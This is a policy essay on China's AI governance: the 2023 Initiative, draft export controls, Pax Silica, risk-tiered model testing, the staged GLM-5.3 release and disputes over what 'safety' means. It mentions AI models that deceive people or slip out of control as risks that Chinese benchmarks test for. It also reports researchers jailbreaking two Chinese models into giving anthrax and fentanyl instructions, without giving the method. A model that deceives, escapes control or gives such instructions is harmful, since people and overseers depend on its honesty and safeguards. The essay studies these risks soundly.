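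The controls do not plainly break the Initiative. In the Chinese text, China opposed "malicious" disruption of supply, and the ministry now says that its measures target no particular country and guard against misuse by hostile groups. The United States defends its chip controls on close to the same grounds. China's draft is narrower in one respect, since it leaves most AI technology free to export, but with it China gives up the fourth premise of its argument. Once China accepts that security can justify withholding AI technology, it can still object that the American controls are too broad or insincere, but it can no longer object that security is an illegitimate reason for them.

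The ministry also promised "more facilitation and support" for technology exports that WAICO's members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This could be the first material benefit of joining, but it could also make a country's access to restricted Chinese technology depend partly on belonging to an organisation that China founded. WAICO is open to new members, but a poor country that preferred to stay neutral would get less help than one that joined. That is hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI.

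### Pax Silica and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including Germany, Chile, Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

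The Initiative objects to groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Pax Silica resembles such a group in that the United States leads it and China is outside it, but its stated purpose is to protect its members' supplies, and its declaration does not itself cut anyone off. Its members also do not seem to have to choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan apparently belongs to WAICO as well, and if so, it can seek both American investment and Chinese training. Several participants at Brookings still worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would harden the division of AI governance into an American and a Chinese side. Others doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer, as it had no public plan and little money. The State Department planned three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each, the first to speed shipments through Panama's ports.

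China's argument gained most from an American decision that did not target a specific rival. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. The department cited national security and later lifted the restrictions. But even a short ban showed foreign customers, including those in allied countries, that Washington could cut off a service they relied on. Many Pax Silica signatories then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to leading American models. Kitson's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the measures might give Chinese companies an advantage.

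The United States can say that its chip rules target one country's military and that the harm to others is a side effect. It could not say that about its action in June, which shut out foreigners in general. For a third country choosing between suppliers, the June action is better evidence for China's view than any of the chip rules. It is a reason to prefer downloaded models in particular. China's draft controls would not restrict online access, but online access is also what a government can most easily withdraw, as the Anthropic case showed.

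China has since extended its complaint to purchasing decisions. On 20 October, four days after publishing its own draft controls, it protested against an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Chinese companies lose customers under the order, but it does not stop China from developing AI, which is what the Initiative is about. China also has little standing to complain about a closed market. American companies withhold their AI services from China, as Lohn pointed out, but China's internet filters also block those services.

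Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would respect another society's independence in AI if China's own political interests were at stake. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model from Taiwanese government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to rely less on Chinese models. She finds it "hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort", despite its stated respect for other cultures. Taiwan is an unusual case because Beijing does not recognise it as a country and so would not grant it a country's rights under the Initiative. But Costigan's wider point, that China would put its political preferences before its promises of equality, also applies to recognised states. If the draft export rules take effect, Chinese officials will be able to act on those preferences whenever a foreign buyer needs a licence.

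## Testing by risk level, and what the 2025 Action Plan added

Under China's draft export rules, a model with 2 trillion parameters or more would need a licence. Officials can easily check a model's size, but size is a poor guide to danger, because a small model trained to attack computer networks can do more harm than a large one trained to translate. Testing by risk level is meant to judge danger better. Testers find out what a system can do, and the rules get stricter as the likely harm grows.

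A government running such a scheme has to decide which risks to test for, what result moves a model into a higher tier, who does the testing, and what happens to a model that does badly. A scheme can fail on any one of these. For example, developers who test their own models have a reason to stop looking before they find a problem, and if a bad result has no consequences, the tests only produce information. The Initiative specifies none of the four.

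### What the Action Plan added

China released a longer document at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. Most of the thirteen points in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) concern development, such as data, energy and the use of AI in industry. On safety and related subjects, it differs from the Initiative as follows:

| Subject | The Initiative (2023) | The Action Plan (2025) |
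|---|---|---|
| Testing | A system based on risk levels, with tiered management | "Explore" tiered management; build a testing system; regularly assess AI in public services |
| Accepting other countries' tests | Nothing | Platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| Threats and emergencies | No scheme for sharing information | Share information on risks and threats; develop emergency response |
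| Open source | Share the technology | Also write safety guidelines and a compliance system for open-source communities |
| United Nations | Support talks on a new institution | Use the UN as "the main channel"; support its scientific panel and Global Dialogue |
| Military AI | Be "prudent and responsible" | Nothing |
| Exclusive groups and supply barriers | Opposed | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |

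Mutual recognition, the most practical of the additions, means that one country accepts the results of tests done in another, so developers do not have to repeat them. China listed it among what leading AI countries should do for developing ones. A government with no testers of its own would gain a lot, but it would also be accepting someone else's view of which risks matter.

The Action Plan is more detailed than the Initiative, but it does not answer the four questions either. It is slightly weaker on risk tiers, since it only asks countries to "explore" them.

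Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on the conference, found strong support in the plan for joint testing and emergency protocols. But Concordia AI called the practical impact uncertain, because the plan came from the conference rather than the central government, and nobody had named an organization to carry it out. Concordia AI hosted one of the conference's forums and so had reason to be generous, which gives its caution more weight. The plan did not replace the Initiative. In November 2025 China sent the 2023 text to a UN commission on science and technology as its submission on AI, published as UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025).

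A year later, the plan's ideas had stronger sponsors but were not much more specific. The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments sponsored the July 2026 cooperation plan, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). Its safety section proposes open platforms for sharing best practices. Judging by the summary in Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), this repeats a sentence of the 2025 plan almost word for word. The conference's closing document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), still referred to "exploring" tiers and called for mutual recognition of standards, not of test results. Its one new request was that leading AI companies fit their models with guardrails and deploy the most advanced ones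 safely.

Two other Chinese proposals from the same day were no firmer. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that a plan on AI ethics included tiered risk prevention but left countries to act according to their own conditions. The Cyberspace Administration proposed common standards and safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That proposal is not binding, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026).

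The most direct step toward shared evaluation was the Chinese research institute's invitation, in July 2026, to pool evaluation methods. This is a sensible place to start because countries need comparable methods before they can accept each other's results, but the invitation does not oblige anyone to accept them. Some people in China are interested in going further. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference, wrote in Asia Society's collection that several Chinese contacts had, unprompted, suggested an international standard for safety evaluation. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

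Work on emergency response moved fastest, though only inside China. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, published a guide to classifying AI incidents, grading their severity and responding to them. Concordia AI noted that the guide did not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. Progress on open-source safety was slower. In a paper reviewed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (spring 2026), the legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe wrote that China still lacked adequate means to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They proposed a permanent centre that would sort models into three tiers by capability and reach.

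### How China tests models at home

China already has one compulsory test. Before a company can legally launch a model for the public, it must register the model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet that agency's standards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the standard that took effect in November 2025. Developers must guard against 31 listed risks, keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include "undermining national unity and social stability".

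The state lists the risks this test covers, the developer runs the questions, and a model that does not meet the standard cannot legally launch. But the test is not tiered by capability, so a weak chatbot needs the same 2,000 questions as a model that can hack into a bank. Most of the effort goes into testing what a model says rather than what it can do.

TC260 has tried to cover more dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, not law. The framework is also the clearest case of a Chinese institution acting on the Initiative. TC260 wrote in the introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) that its purpose was to put the Initiative into effect. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, with finer classes of risk and principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). By 23 September 2026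 Concordia AI was analysing version 3.0. Both later versions revise the 2024 document, so they derive from the Initiative whether or not they cite it again.

The framework covers two dangers that the Initiative does not name. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework recognises the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction and the loss of control over AI, and calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks. Because the Cyberspace Administration guided the work, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the framework as a preview of technical standards and possibly regulation.

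More than two years after the Initiative called for a system based on risk levels, China's main standards body, TC260, was still developing standards for grading risk. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate the risks of advanced models and to explore mutual recognition of test results with other countries. Concordia AI reported that the group's priorities for 2026 include grading the security of AI applications.

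Testing for more serious risks is voluntary and patchy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, and it has usually published results without naming the models. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

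Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have come closest to answering all four questions, in their 2025 framework for advanced models. It covers seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment, while crossing a "red line" means the risk is intolerable and development or deployment should stop. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests. The framework is weaker on who does the testing and what authority they have. Paul Triolo, also writing for Asia Society, found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can legally demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings affect approval. The lab also builds its own models, and its director now chairs the group that writes the standards.

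### Company promises and the China AI Safety and Development Association

Some Chinese developers promised to test for severe risks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a similar Chinese text, which promised safety teams, safety tests and more openness about their models. In October 2025 Elmgren, Singer and Guest, who study Chinese AI policy, reported in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled the commitments, though they added that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

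The expanded July 2025 version of the Chinese commitments asks companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but does not define those risks, and it drops the earlier references to agents and robots. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company does. Sources differ on who signed. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original seventeen, while Elmgren and his co-authors noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. This may be because a website combined the lists from both rounds. In February 2026, thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agents.

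At least one company, Z.ai, has shared more about how it assesses risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety. The index's reviewers still found that companies' disclosures covered important kinds of risk poorly and that outside reviews were far from independent.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which might have served as an independent tester, began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that, unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test advanced models. It describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai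 AI Lab, that mainly represents China abroad. In October 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

The coalition has some advantages. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed that the government supports it, and its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Several of its leaders have worried about such risks for years. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to take part in global discussions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation in Shanghai would take over the coalition's international role. If so, CnAISDA would need a domestic task to justify its existence, and testing is the obvious one.

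### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows how a dangerous capability is handled in practice. The model was unusually good at hacking, and its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), usually publishes its models' weights. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The same week, researchers reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

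Z.ai held back the weights for a time because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay is useful because a company can block abusive users while it runs a model on its own servers, and defenders can repair flaws in the meantime. Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards.

The type of risk in this case, cyberattack, and the consequence, a delay, are both clear. The answers to the other two questions are weaker. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan sets a level of hacking ability at which a developer should hold back, and Z.ai was judging a product it wanted to sell. A rival with the same results could have released everything immediately. China's draft export rules would not clearly settle such a case either, since they require a licence for tools that find software flaws but grant one automatically for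 open-source releases.

Still, Z.ai accepted a disadvantage that its competitors could have exploited, which no company did just by signing the commitments. It may not be alone. In October, Concordia AI reported curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. These moves are better evidence of changing conduct than the commitments are, but nothing ties them to the Initiative, and fear of being blamed for a major attack would be enough to explain them.

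### The dispute over what "safety" means

Foreign observers disagree about whether China means the same thing by "safety" as they do. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argues that in China the word often means political control. He cites the registration standard and a set of sample questions, sold as a supplement, that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. He also asked three Chinese models about exchange programmes to preserve Uyghur culture. Two gave only a stock reply about government policy, and the third recommended some programmes while praising the government's work. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 commitments had helped with the standard, so he doubts that their promise of "safety" meant what foreign readers took it to mean.

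Graylin heard much the same from contacts close to the regulators, who said safety in practice means security and information control. Developers told him they treated safety as a compliance matter. He expects proposals about loss of control to get little support in Beijing, and sees better prospects for cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Triolo came back from the same conference more optimistic. He saw a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that treat the risks of advanced models as an engineering problem.

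Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different tests. The compulsory ones are largely political, as Colville says, and the ones that resemble British or American work are voluntary. A model must therefore pass the political tests to launch, while a poor result on deception or biological weapons has no fixed consequence. For mutual recognition, a foreign government that accepted a Chinese certificate would need to know which kind of test it was based on.

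In a later article, the China Media Project warned that "well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI amplify China's many regulations and promises, and that outsiders should judge these against how the models behave. In about five minutes, its staff got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl, using a trick that OpenAI had long since blocked. This was a demonstration on two models, not a systematic survey, but it concerned exactly the dangers that the voluntary commitments were supposed to address. The article also quotes an official commentary saying that TC260's framework will "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

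The criticism of Concordia AI is only partly fair, because some of the strongest evidence of a problem comes from its own monitoring. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk score for loss of control rose by 50% in a year, and the highest for biological risk rose by 38%. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores, while the scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early and then improved. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But the monitor has no power over developers, so a model that crosses the threshold can stay on the market.

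Those who hope for more rely mainly on what Chinese leaders and scientists have said. MIRI's memo cites Xi's July 2026 call to "forestall loss of control" and warnings from the scientists who lead CnAISDA, including Andrew Yao, who said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The memo shows that the idea of losing control has reached the top of the Chinese state, but not that anyone is now required to test for it.

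Specialists on China were more careful with Xi's words. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's collection that this was his first known reference specifically to loss of control over AI. She was not convinced that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. A party journal had published an essay the day before that used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote that leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of their speeches, but Xi gave it a prominent place, along with the need for an early warning system. She thinks Beijing worried less when Chinese models lagged behind and has more reason to engage now that they are close to the best.

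Judging from the speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. If she is right, the Cyberspace Administration could add hacking and biological weapons to the tests that companies already have to pass to register a model, and refuse to register one that is too capable in either area.
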